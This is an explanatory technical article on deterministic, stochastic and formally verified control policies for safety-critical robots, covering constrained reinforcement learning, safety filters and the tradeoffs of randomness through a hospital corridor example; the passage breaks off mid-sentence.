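# Verified deterministic policies and flexible stochastic policies in safety-critical robotics

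## What are deterministic, stochastic and verified policies?

In robotics, a policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers still write many policies by hand, but a growing number of robots run policies learned from demonstrations or trial and error, usually neural networks. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution from which the robot draws its action. A policy is verified when someone has proved mathematically that a model of the robot, acting under the policy, meets a stated property in every case the property covers.

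When a robot's failure can injure someone, choosing between a deterministic and a stochastic policy involves some tradeoff. A deterministic policy is generally easier to prove safe, but a stochastic policy can represent several ways of doing the same task, and many current robot-learning methods produce stochastic policies.

Take, as an example, a delivery robot that drives along a hospital corridor while a person walks towards it. The robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, or slow down and stop. (All figures for this corridor are illustrative.)

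### States, actions and policies

The state s describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, and the location of the walls. An action a is a command that the robot can carry out, such as a steering angle together with a wheel speed. States and actions are usually combined in a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the corridor, P represents the uncertainty about whether the person will step aside, keep walking or stop to read a phone. The reward might be a point for every metre of progress towards the ward. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, usually aiming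 for the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

A real robot rarely has access to the whole state. Its camera and laser scanner provide an observation, which leaves out things such as a person's intention to turn into a doorway. The policy therefore has to choose actions based on that observation or a history of observations.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives the standard definitions for policies without memory. A deterministic policy is a function from states to actions, a = μ(s). A stochastic policy is a function from states to probability distributions over actions. The robot samples its action from that distribution, a ~ π(· | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. With the person directly ahead, μ might always give "left", while π might give "left"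 with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3. A deterministic policy is therefore a special case of a stochastic one, with all the probability on a single action.

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with known probabilities:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the person steps into the robot's path with probability 0.2 if the robot goes left and 0.1 if it goes right. Under the 70/30 policy, the two end up face to face with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Under the policy that always goes left, the probability is 0.2. A deterministic policy removes the robot's randomness but not the person's, so the outcome remains uncertain.

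### Three meanings of determinism

Engineers use the word "deterministic" for at least three properties, and a robot can have any of them without the others.

One action per state is the property just defined, and the word has this meaning from here on.

A computation is reproducible if the same program, given the same input, returns exactly the same output. A stochastic policy can be reproducible if the engineer records the seed of the random number generator. A deterministic neural network may not be reproducible, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The results usually differ only in the last digits, but when "left" and "right" have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the policy chooses.

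Guaranteed response time means the command always arrives before a fixed deadline. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the computer is working, so a sensible target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. If a robot driving at 1 metre per second and a person walking at 1.4 are moving towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by almost half a metre during a delay of 0.2 seconds. A safety proof that assumes ten commands per second does not cover a robot that sometimes issues only four, even if its policy is deterministic.

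### Deterministic and verified are independent properties

Determinism alone does not make a robot safe. A robot that always drives straight ahead at full speed has a deterministic policy, and it will hit anyone in its path. Verification adds a proof that a property holds in every execution of a model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts verification with falsification, which searches for an input that breaks the property. A falsification search that finds no such input does not prove that the property holds.

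All four combinations exist in the literature:

- **Deterministic and verified.** Manganaris and colleagues describe work by Sun and co-authors from 2019, who verified a neural network controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a laser scanner. The proof assumed linear dynamics and a network built from simple piecewise-linear units.
- **Deterministic and unverified.** OpenVLA-OFT is a vision-language-action model, that is, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. One version learns by regression and outputs a single action. Gao and colleagues report that it succeeded in 95.3% of episodes on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. That is a test score, and no proof accompanies it.
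- **Stochastic and unverified.** A second version of the same model produces its actions by diffusion, which transforms random noise into an action. It scored 95.4%.
- **Stochastic and verified.** Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained stochastic policies on several simulated benchmarks and then proved upper bounds on their probability of failure.

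A proof also applies only to the exact policy analysed. If an engineer verifies a simplified version that always takes the most probable action, and then deploys the stochastic policy, the proof doesn't cover the deployed policy. Gross and Spieker compared two such versions of a policy they had trained for a computer game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0 for the simplified version and 1 for the stochastic one. The property had no time limit, so a rare bad action that could keep recurring made an eventual collision certain.

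A deterministic policy doesn't always allow a yes-or-no claim either. Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied deterministic policies on systems that can malfunction at runtime, and its result was also a bound on the failure probability. If the corridor robot's brakes fail once in a million commands, the best claim about it is probabilistic, whatever policy it uses.

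### Four meanings of flexibility

The usual argument for stochastic policies is that they are more flexible, but people mean rather different things by this.

A task may have several equally good solutions, such as passing a person on the left or on the right, and people who demonstrate the task will probably use both. A deterministic policy can also use both sides, but it always chooses the same side in the same state. Its choice could depend, for example, on which wall the person is walking nearer to.

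A safety rule may forbid some actions and allow the rest. Gross and Spieker define a permissive policy as one that returns a set of actions for each state, for instance {left, stop} when the person is close to the right-hand wall. The policy doesn't assign probabilities to these actions. Another component, such as a planner or a learner, picks one from the set and can do so deterministically or at random.

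*Exploration and adaptation.* A learner has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and it often chooses them at random. After deployment, the robot may have to adjust to a heavier load or worn tyres. This adjustment does not require random actions, but it changes the policy, so a proof about the old policy does not apply to the new one.

A stochastic policy can make a robot less predictable to an opponent. Someone who knows that a robot always gives way can use it to block a corridor for fun. Game theory addresses this kind of problem with mixed strategies, which randomise over moves, and Bacci and Parker list adversarial settings among the uses of stochastic policies. They also list symmetry breaking. Two identical robots that meet at a doorway and follow the same deterministic rule may both wait indefinitely, while a random delay soon lets one of them through. In both cases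 the randomness itself is useful, and a larger choice of actions would not replace it.

### What a safety claim promises the person

For the person in the corridor, the kind of safety guarantee the robot has matters more than how it picks a side. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety claims by strength. Hard constraints are the strongest and hold at every step, while probabilistic constraints hold with at least a stated probability. At the weakest level, which includes limits on expected cost, the method only encourages safe behaviour. The evidence for statistical guarantees comes from sampled runs instead of an analysis of a model.

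| Claim | Typical form | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The robot is never moving when it touches someone | A promise for this passage and every other, within the assumptions of the proof |
| Bounded failure probability | Pr(collision within k steps) ≤ p | A chance of collision on this passage of at most p, according to the model |
| Expected cost under a limit | E[Σ c_t] ≤ d | A limit on average harm over many passages |
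| Statistical guarantee | At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below some bound | Evidence about passages that resemble the tests |

The hard constraint in the table applies to the robot's motion at the moment of contact, because a robot cannot prevent a person from walking into it. Brunke and colleagues stress that any guarantee depends on the assumptions in the problem's formulation. If the proof assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, it does not cover a child who runs faster than that. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers hard constraints appropriate where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they need accurate models and tend to make the system conservative. In the corridor, a conservative robot stops for people it could have passed.

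A bound on failure probability can apply to each step or to a whole passage. If a constraint holds with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it holds throughout a 200-step passage with a probability of only about 0.82. A bound on the whole passage is therefore more useful to the person.

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to an MDP, and the learner maximises reward while keeping each expected cost within a budget d. Suppose that a light brush costs 1, a serious collision costs 100, and d is 0.1 per passage. A robot that brushes against one person in ten meets this budget, and so does a robot that seriously injures one person in a thousand. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy a bound on expected cost and still have a rare catastrophic run.

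Some papers describe such a budget as holding "with high probability", which can mislead. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the probability refers to randomness in the learning process. The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy the method selects will respect the budget on average. It does not give the probability that any single run is safe.

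Statistical guarantees need no model of the robot's inner workings, but they need many trials. If a robot completes n independent passages without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Gao and colleagues give bounds of 13.9% after 20 collision-free trials and 5.8% after 50. To support a claim of less than one collision in a thousand passages, the robot would need about 3,000 passages without a collision. Gao and colleagues add that such bounds do not establish robustness when conditions change, so 3,000 passages on a quiet ward would not show how the robot behaves in an emergency department.

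### Three routes to a safe robot

Most of the work on this problem follows one of three routes, which differ in what the engineer tries to prove.

To produce a verified fixed policy, an engineer trains a deterministic policy, freezes it and proves a property of it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot whose network scores three actions: forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. The engineer starts from the sensor reading for an obstacle directly ahead and defines the set of all readings within a given sensor error of it. The proof has to show that "forward" never has the highest score for any reading in this set.

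That covers one decision. For the whole passage, the engineer must show that no run from any permitted starting state reaches a collision. This also requires a model of how the robot and the person move. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety as small errors build up over a long run. If the proof for the whole passage succeeds, a hard constraint protects the person from a collision.

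A stochastic policy, under which a robot may go left one day and right the next, can be verified by bounding its probability of failure. Bacci and Parker fix a number of steps k and a threshold p, and ask whether the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps is at most p from every starting state. Because a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, Bacci and Parker group similar states and compute, for each group, the lowest and highest probability that the policy gives to each action. The worst case over these ranges gives an upper bound on the true failure probability.

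**An unverified policy behind a verified filter.** The engineer proves nothing about the policy, which may be deterministic or stochastic and of any size. A separate layer checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors, and changes or replaces it if necessary. Engineers call this layer a shield when they compute it from a finite model, and a safety filter when it works on continuous motion. In the corridor, the policy may propose either side. The filter allows the proposed action if there is enough room and otherwise substitutes a safe one, such as braking.

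The check has to cover the robot's future states as well as its current one. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that is still within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it starts braking only when a stationary person is one metre ahead, it cannot stop in time.

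A filter that does look ahead can enforce a hard constraint for the person even though nobody has verified the policy, and the engineer can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. The constraint then holds only if the filter's safe set is correct, its model of the robot is accurate enough, and a safe action is available whenever the filter needs one. Marzari and colleagues observe that verifying a filter learned from data is a problem in its own right.

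## Why does safety-oriented learning so often end in a deterministic policy?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy under a limit on expected cost. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) both point out that this approach has traditionally produced stochastic policies. One practical reason is that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction improves the expected result, need a variety of actions to learn from. Another is that linear programming efficiently finds the best stochastic policy in finite models.

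A policy is usually deterministic either because an engineer turns off its randomness after training and before deployment, or because its control method computes a single command. Engineers face several pressures to make policies deterministic, and some of these require determinism much less strictly than others.

### Unbounded noise and hard limits

In a common stochastic policy for continuous commands, a network outputs a mean command and the robot adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some draws will exceed any limit the engineer sets.

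Suppose the corridor robot must never command more than 1 metre per second near a person. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second, and the network holds the mean at 0.85, three standard deviations below the limit, so 0.135% of sampled commands exceed the limit. At ten commands per second, the robot samples 36,000 commands an hour, and about 49 of them are unsafe. A 200-step passage has a 24% chance of containing at least one unsafe command.

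Lowering the mean to 0.70 gives a margin of six standard deviations and cuts the rate to about 0.00004 unsafe draws an hour, or one in roughly 28,000 hours. That may well be acceptable under a bound on failure probability, although a fleet of 1,000 such robots would still produce one about every 28 hours, and every robot would drive more slowly all the time. No margin is wide enough to satisfy a hard constraint, because the probability of an unsafe draw never reaches zero.

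A stochastic policy samples each command independently, so a long sequence of unsafe commands has some positive probability. A single unsafe command doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since a heavy robot barely responds to a spike lasting a tenth of a second, but a proof of a hard constraint has to cover the long sequences as well.

The engineer could also keep the noise but bound it. If the robot discards any draw more than three standard deviations from the mean, a mean of 0.85 respects the limit at every step. So hard constraints rule out unbounded noise but allow other kinds of randomness. Removing the noise altogether is the easiest fix, and it lets the robot drive right up to the limit.

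### Controllers that compute one command

Many controllers with hard constraints solve an optimisation problem at each step to find the lowest-cost command that keeps the predicted motion within its limits. The solution is a single command, so the resulting policy is deterministic even though determinism was not a requirement.

Rozada and colleagues describe the classic case, constrained regulation, in which a controller has to bring a linear system to a target despite random disturbances, with quadratic penalties on distance and effort and fixed bounds on states and actions. The optimal policy is deterministic because varying a command around the same average raises the average quadratic penalty. A constant command of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, while alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.26.

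A person in the robot's path makes the planning problem nonconvex. Passing on the left or the right may be equally good, but the average of the two paths leads straight into the person. The solver still returns a path on only one side, often the one nearer to its starting guess.

### Verification and traceability

Most tools for verifying neural networks take a fixed function as input. If a policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the engineer can give these tools only the network that computes the mean, and the proof does not cover the noise. Bacci and Parker's proofs cover stochastic policies, but they only bound the probability of failure. An engineer who wants a yes-or-no answer will usually deploy a deterministic policy that always takes the mean action.

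Engineers also want behaviour they can repeat and explain. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) gives reliability, safety and traceability as reasons why real applications often demand deterministic policies. McMahan adds that such policies are easy to implement and help multiple agents coordinate. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) requires determinism for explainability. All three offer these reasons as motivation without testing them.

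Predictability for the people nearby seems a better reason than traceability to use a deterministic policy. A nurse who has seen the robot give way at a doorway can expect it to do so again. Traceability alone is a fairly weak reason, because an engineer can also reconstruct a stochastic policy's command after an incident if the log includes the random draw. Whether certification rules require determinism is a separate question.

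McMahan's example of the trouble with the usual policies is a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. The lane changes come from randomness, but the car runs out of fuel because its fuel use is limited only on average, and a deterministic policy can have the same problem. McMahan therefore also studies deterministic policies under stricter constraints, where the total cost must stay within budget in every possible run, or at every moment of every run.

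### Training with noise, then switching it off

An engineer can keep the benefits of random exploration by training with noise and removing it at the end. Montenegro and colleagues analyse this procedure for their algorithm C-PG.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and J₀(θ) the expected total of the negative reward, which C-PG tries to minimise. Each expected cost J_i(θ) has a budget b_i. The usual way to handle such budgets is a Lagrangian, which attaches a price λ_i ≥ 0 to every unit of overspending. C-PG uses a regularised version:

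L_ω(θ, λ) = J₀(θ) + Σ_i λ_i (J_i(θ) − b_i) − (ω/2)‖λ‖²

In each iteration, the robot or its simulator runs the noisy policy in a batch of trials. C-PG uses these trials to estimate how L_ω changes with θ, then adjusts θ slightly to lower L_ω. Using the updated θ, it then adjusts the Lagrange multipliers slightly to raise L_ω. Each multiplier rises while its cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is back within the limit, though never below zero.

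The last term of the formula, with strength ω, keeps the Lagrange multipliers small. Without it, the updates to the policy and the multipliers can circle the solution indefinitely. Some earlier proofs cover only the average over all iterations, but the guarantee for C-PG covers the last iteration, which produces the policy an engineer deploys.

Regularising the Lagrange multipliers can make training settle on a policy that violates a constraint. For a given θ, the best multiplier is max(0, J_i − b_i)/ω, which is positive only if J_i exceeds its limit b_i. If the correct multiplier is 2 and ω is 0.01, training settles at about 0.02 over the limit. Montenegro and colleagues suggest lowering the limit by a matching amount. In most of their experiments ω was 0.0001, which would make the overshoot in this example negligible.

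C-PG can add its noise in two places, in both cases around an underlying deterministic policy μ_θ:

- *On the actions.* The robot executes a = μ_θ(s) + ε, with a new ε at every step. In the corridor, the steering jitters ten times a second.
- *On the parameters.* The robot draws θ′ = θ + ε once, at the start of a run, and follows μ_θ′ to the end. It might keep slightly too far left for one whole passage and slightly too far right for the next. Within each run the policy is deterministic.

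Switching off the noise, by setting ε to zero and deploying μ_θ, changes each expected cost by at most L·σ·√d. σ is the size of the noise, and L measures how sharply the expected costs respond to changes in the actions or parameters. The dimension d is the number of action components for noise on actions, and the number of parameters for noise on parameters. For a robot with two command components and a network of 10,000 parameters, √d is about 1.4 for noise on actions and 100 for noise on parameters. However, L also grows with the length of the run for noise on actions, which loosens the bound.

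The convergence proof requires the noisy and noise-free problems each to have a saddle point, where neither updating the policy nor updating the Lagrange multipliers brings any improvement. It also requires that the gradient be small only where the policy is close to the global optimum, up to a constant, which rules out poor local optima. This holds for some tabular policies but is hard to check for a neural network. Expected costs must vary smoothly with parameters and actions. A collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact can break this condition, unless randomness elsewhere in the system smooths the average. Finally, the gradient estimates must have bounded variance, and Gaussian noise meets the condition Montenegro and colleagues set for this.

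Less noise means a smaller change when the engineer switches it off, but the variance of the gradient estimates grows as 1/σ², so training needs more runs. To come within ε of the optimum (here ε is the error tolerance, not the noise), the theory sets σ and ω in proportion to ε. The number of samples then grows at a rate between ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸, ignoring a logarithmic factor, depending on the strength of the gradient condition that holds.

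Even then, the error bound keeps a constant term. The Lagrange multipliers can be as large as a multiple of 1/ω, so the bound on the loss from switching off the noise contains σ/ω, which stays constant when σ and ω shrink at the same rate. The proof therefore establishes convergence to the best deterministic policy only up to that constant. Montenegro and colleagues also concede that such low noise may be impractical because it slows learning.

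C-PG was tested in simulation, with five runs per setting. On a linear control task with a cost on the actions, switching off action noise reduced the cost enough to keep the deterministic policies consistently within the cost limit, as one would expect when the noise itself adds to the control effort. On a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, the cost was the energy used for control, and the noise variance ranged from 0.01 to 1. The gap in cost between the noisy and noise-free policies widened as the noise grew. Too much noise on the parameters also impaired learning, and an intermediate level gave the best deterministic policy within the cost limit. In practice, an engineer would have to find that level by trial. Every constraint limited an average cost, so the results do not apply to hard constraints.

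### Learning the deterministic policy directly

Rozada and colleagues propose D-PGPD, an algorithm whose policy is deterministic from the start, so it has no noise to switch off. Deterministic policies can be worse than stochastic ones in finite constrained models, but D-PGPD is meant for continuous models in which no single state has a positive probability. A Gaussian disturbance to the robot's motion ensures this after the first step, but the starting position must also be random, with no single position having a positive probability. Under this assumption, some deterministic policy does as well as any stochastic one, and Rozada and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian approach loses nothing by searching only among deterministic policies.

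At each iteration t, D-PGPD chooses a new action for every state:

π_{t+1}(s) = argmax_a [ A(s, a) − (1/2η)‖a − π_t(s)‖² ]

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's current action, counting both the reward and the weighted constraint and subtracting a penalty for large actions. The second term keeps the new action close to the old one, and the step size η sets how close. At the same time, the algorithm updates the constraint's weight by a regularised gradient step, much as C-PG does.

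The maximisation is tractable only if the value is concave in the action, with a single peak. Linear systems with quadratic penalties meet this condition. In the corridor with a person in the middle, the value has one peak on the left and another on the right, so it is not concave. A stronger penalty on large actions can merge the peaks, but the error bound grows with the penalty.

With an exact model, D-PGPD needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ iterations, up to a logarithmic factor. Without one, it has to estimate the action values from about ε⁻¹² simulated runs per iteration, or about ε⁻¹⁸ runs in total. Montenegro and colleagues quote this rate and call it unsatisfactory. Halving the error multiplies the number of runs by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, compared with 64 to 256 for C-PG. The comparison is not exact, because the assumptions differ and the bound for C-PG keeps its constant term. Rozada and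 colleagues present their rate as the first of its kind for continuous constrained problems and expect that others can improve it.

Montenegro and colleagues also object that a deterministic learner depends on randomness in its environment to discover new situations. The sampled version of D-PGPD avoids this problem by starting its runs from states and actions drawn from a preset distribution. This works in a simulator, but a real robot cannot be repeatedly started in dangerous states, such as moving at full speed in front of a patient.

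Rozada and colleagues tested the sampled version of D-PGPD on a navigation task where an agent must reach the origin under a velocity constraint. Over 40,000 iterations, the oscillations died down and the policy settled within the constraint. PGDual, an earlier method, reached a similar average reward but kept oscillating, so its last policy could violate the constraint. The results followed the same pattern on a fluid control task. However, when Montenegro and colleagues repeated the navigation experiment and added C-PG, they reported significant variance and instability for both D-PGPD and PGDual, while C-PG converged faster and kept to the constraint better. The ranking is not settled, because each team found its own algorithm more stable and C-PG ran with a shorter horizon than the other two.

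### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Finding the best deterministic policy for a finite model under an expectation constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the model's size. McMahan credits the proof to Feinberg (2000).

To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose the corridor robot is sent through one of three corridors at random on each trip and can drive fast or slowly in each. Its expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.10. The figures below already include the probability of each corridor.

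| Corridor | Average seconds saved by driving fast | Added expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.06 |
| B | 5 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 |

Driving fast in corridor A saves the most time per unit of cost, but it leaves a budget of just 0.04, which is too little to drive fast in B or C as well. The robot then saves only 7 seconds. The best deterministic choice is to drive slowly in A and fast in B and C, which saves 10 seconds. This is the knapsack problem of packing indivisible items into a limited space, and it becomes hard with many items. A stochastic policy can divide an item, for example by driving fast in B on 80% of visits, so it can choose corridors in order of time saved per unit of cost until the budget runs out.

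The example also shows why dynamic programming, the standard method, fails. It works backwards from the end of a run and chooses the best action in each state separately. Here the right action in corridor B depends on what the robot would have done in corridor A, which it does not enter on this trip. McMahan calls these cyclic dependencies. Under some constraints, such as a single limit on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds its budget, it is NP-hard to find any deterministic policy that complies, let alone the best one.

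McMahan's approximation scheme inverts the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given expected reward. It adds a demand to the state, which is the reward the policy still has to earn. When the policy picks an action, it also assigns a demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the probability-weighted sum of these demands meets the current demand. In the example, the policy would assign a demand to each corridor at the start of the trip, and the action in B would depend only on the demand for B.

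Dividing the demand among the next states is again a knapsack problem. The scheme solves it approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the running totals. It rounds only rewards, not costs, so rounding can lose some reward but cannot cause the policy to exceed the budget.

For any ε > 0, the scheme either reports correctly that no deterministic policy meets the budget, or returns one that does, with an expected reward at most ε below the best. Its running time is of order H⁷S⁵A·r³/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and r the largest reward per step. The result settled a question open for nearly 25 years, but the scheme can still require a lot of computation. For a corridor model with 1,000 states, 3 actions and 200 steps, with r and ε both 1, the worst-case bound is about 4 × 10³¹ operations. McMahan mentions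 a faster variant, but a robot with continuous states would need a much finer model.

The scheme also works only for finite models, and its policies need memory. Since the action depends on the remaining demand, the robot can act differently in the same physical state depending on its history. An engineer who wants determinism for traceability would have to log the demand as well as the physical state.

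### When learning never settles

Lee and colleagues set a requirement, which they call uniform optimality, that seems natural for a safety-critical robot. In every state, the policy should take the best-performing action whose probability of eventual failure is at most θ (here a threshold, not the parameters), or the least unsafe action if none qualifies. Requiring the policy to be both uniformly optimal and deterministic can make learning oscillate forever.

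Their example has two ordinary states, a failure state and a goal. Each step lowers the score by 1, so shorter runs score better, even if they end in failure. In the first state the agent chooses left, towards failure, or right, towards the second state, and moves as intended with probability 0.7. In the second state it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first state. Going left gives shorter runs on average. The threshold is a failure probability of 0.85, which suits the demonstration but is far too high for any real robot.

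The learner estimates the risk of an action by assuming that the agent takes it once and then follows the current policy. The formulas in the paper give these values:

| Current policy in the first state | Estimated risk of going left | Estimated risk of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Suppose the learner starts with "always right". Going left appears to be allowed, with an estimated risk of 0.82, and scores better, so the learner switches to "always left". The risk of going left is then 0.89, which is over the threshold, so the learner switches back, and left appears to be allowed again. The estimate of 0.82 is for an agent that goes left once and right every time after that, which a deterministic policy without memory cannot do in a state it keeps revisiting.

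Lee and colleagues trace the fault to the fixed threshold in this test. An optimal policy needs to beat only alternatives that are no riskier than itself in the same state. By that standard "always right" is stable, because its risk is 0.59 and going left, with a risk of 0.82, no longer counts as an alternative. Their algorithm learns with a model of the system and uses recursive constraints to prevent the oscillation. An approximate version needs less computation and errs on the side of safety.

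They warn that under some training settings the oscillation can look like ordinary noise, especially when a neural network approximates the values and nobody expects exact convergence. In this example, the deployed policy would fail with probability 0.59 or 0.89, depending on the iteration at which the engineer stopped training.

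## What is lost when the randomness is removed?

In a finite MDP where the robot observes the full state and only has to maximise expected reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so removing the randomness doesn't lower the best expected reward the robot can achieve. This is because the value of a random choice among actions is the average of their values, which can't be higher than the best of them. Any loss has to come from something this model leaves out, such as a limit on average risk, a state that the robot can't fully observe, or another agent that reacts to its behaviour. Policies learned from human demonstrations can also perform worse if the training method averages incompatible actions.

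### A budget for average risk

Suppose the corridor robot can pass a person fast or slowly. Passing fast earns 10 and has a collision probability of 0.3, while passing slowly earns 4 and has no risk. The average risk per passage must not exceed 0.1. A robot that always passes fast breaks this limit, so the best deterministic choice is to pass slowly and earn 4. A stochastic policy that passes fast one time in three has an average risk of 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 and earns an average of 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6.

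One objection to the random policy is that anyone who meets the robot after it has drawn "fast" faces a risk of 0.3, three times the limit. The robot has the result of the draw before it moves, so it is taking an action that the limit would forbid as a fixed choice. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries may still accept the policy, because everyone's risk before the draw is 0.1.

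An engineer could get the same averages without randomness by having the robot count its trips and pass fast on every third one. Every third person would then clearly get worse treatment. The stochastic policy also treats a third of people worse on average, but nobody can tell beforehand which people. The same objection applies to a bound on failure probability, because a failure probability is the average of a cost that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise.

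Rozada and colleagues credit Ross and Altman with showing that deterministic policies can be suboptimal in finite constrained models. A classical theorem from the same line of work shows that an optimal policy needs at most K randomisations when there are K expectation constraints. A random choice between two actions in one state counts as one randomisation, and a random choice among three counts as two.

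The proof is a counting argument. Let x(s, a) be how often the robot is in state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less if rewards do too. Finding the best policy is then a linear program with one equation per state, which balances arrivals and departures, and one inequality per constraint. A solvable linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than it has equations and inequalities. With S states, at most S + K of the x(s, a) are therefore positive. Each state the robot visits needs at least one, which leaves at most K for second or third actions. (States it never visits drop out together with their equations.)

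The three corridors in the previous section shared a single budget, so the robot needs to randomise only in corridor B. It then saves 11 seconds on average, compared with 10 without randomising. This loss is much smaller than in the fast-or-slow example, because the budget forces a compromise in only one of several decisions.

Randomizing gains nothing under a hard constraint. Every action that a stochastic policy might draw has to comply, so the policy can't include the risky action even occasionally. The engineer deletes all actions that could break the constraint or lead to a state where the robot can no longer avoid breaking it. This leaves an ordinary MDP, in which some deterministic policy is optimal. The same argument applies to McMahan's budgets, which must hold on every possible run, once the state includes the cost so far. In the fast-or-slow example, the robot under a hard constraint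 earns 4 with either a deterministic or a stochastic policy. It earns 2 less than under the average budget, entirely because the safety requirement is stricter.

The gain from randomness can also vanish in continuous spaces. If no single state has a positive probability, deterministic policies can reach exactly the same combinations of expected reward and expected cost as stochastic policies. D-PGPD depends on this condition, for which Rozada and colleagues rely on results by Feinberg and Piunovskiy.

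Suppose the robot's starting position varies continuously by a few millimetres. The robot can pass fast from a set of positions whose total probability is one third, and slowly from the rest. The position then replaces the coin, and the robot earns 6 with a deterministic policy. A person who meets the robot on a fast trip is no better off. This approach also assumes that the robot can measure such small differences and that its policy can switch abruptly between speeds, which may be difficult for a neural network whose output changes smoothly.

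### Places that look the same

Bacci and Parker list partial observability among the reasons for using stochastic policies. The simplest case has three cells in a row, with a charging station in the middle. The left and right cells look identical to the robot's camera.

A deterministic policy without memory has to give the same command in both outer cells. If the command is "go right", the robot reaches the charger in one step from the left cell, but from the right cell it pushes against the end wall forever. "Go left" has the opposite problem. A robot that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step has a one-half chance of reaching the charger each time, so it arrives in two steps on average from either side.

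A robot with memory doesn't need to toss a coin, and it does better. It can go right first and, if the view hasn't changed, go left. This takes at most two steps, and 1.5 on average if both starting cells are equally likely. The coin-tossing robot has about a 0.1% chance of still being stuck after ten steps, so only the policy with memory is suitable for a hard constraint such as a deadline.

More generally, a robot that remembers all its observations and actions can treat that history as its state, and the argument for ordinary MDPs applies again. But the memory makes verification harder, because the proof has to cover everything the robot might remember as well as every physical state. A marker on one wall would be a simpler solution to this particular problem.

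### Identical robots and observant opponents

We can model the two identical robots that block each other in a doorway as each choosing to go or wait in every round. If both go, they have to stop and back off. If each tosses a fair coin to decide, exactly one goes with probability one half, so they clear the doorway in two rounds on average.

Anything else that distinguishes the robots works too. If the robot with the lower serial number always goes first, the doorway clears in the first round. The random method is mainly useful for robots that can't identify each other or communicate reliably. Both methods still need collision avoidance, because both robots may move at once, either by chance under the coin-tossing rule or because one misreads a serial number.

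A patrol robot that faces an opponent has a more lasting need for randomness. Suppose the robot can guard either a pharmacy or a storeroom each night, and a thief who has studied its habits will break into one of them. A break-in causes a loss of 3 at an unguarded pharmacy, 1 at an unguarded storeroom, and 0 at the guarded site. The best fixed choice is to guard the pharmacy every night, and the thief then robs the storeroom every time, for a loss of 1.

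If the robot guards the pharmacy with probability q, the thief can expect 3(1 − q) there and q in the storeroom. At q = 0.75 both targets are worth 0.75 to the thief, and the average loss falls by a quarter. A robot with memory would still need randomness, because a patient enough observer could also learn a longer fixed schedule. A pseudorandom schedule generated from a secret seed works just as well in practice.

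The loss disappears when nobody is trying to exploit the robot, and most people in a hospital corridor probably aren't. Even against an opponent, the robot only has to be unpredictable about which room it guards. It can still follow a deterministic rule for braking near people.

### How averaging two good paths causes a collision

Imitation learning raises a different problem, because the policy has to reproduce human demonstrations, and people often do different things in the same situation. Researchers call such data multimodal, and each distinct way of doing the task is a mode.

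Say that half of the demonstrators steered the robot 0.5 metres to the left of the person and half steered it 0.5 metres to the right. A policy trained by least-squares regression outputs one sideways offset x and minimises the average squared error:

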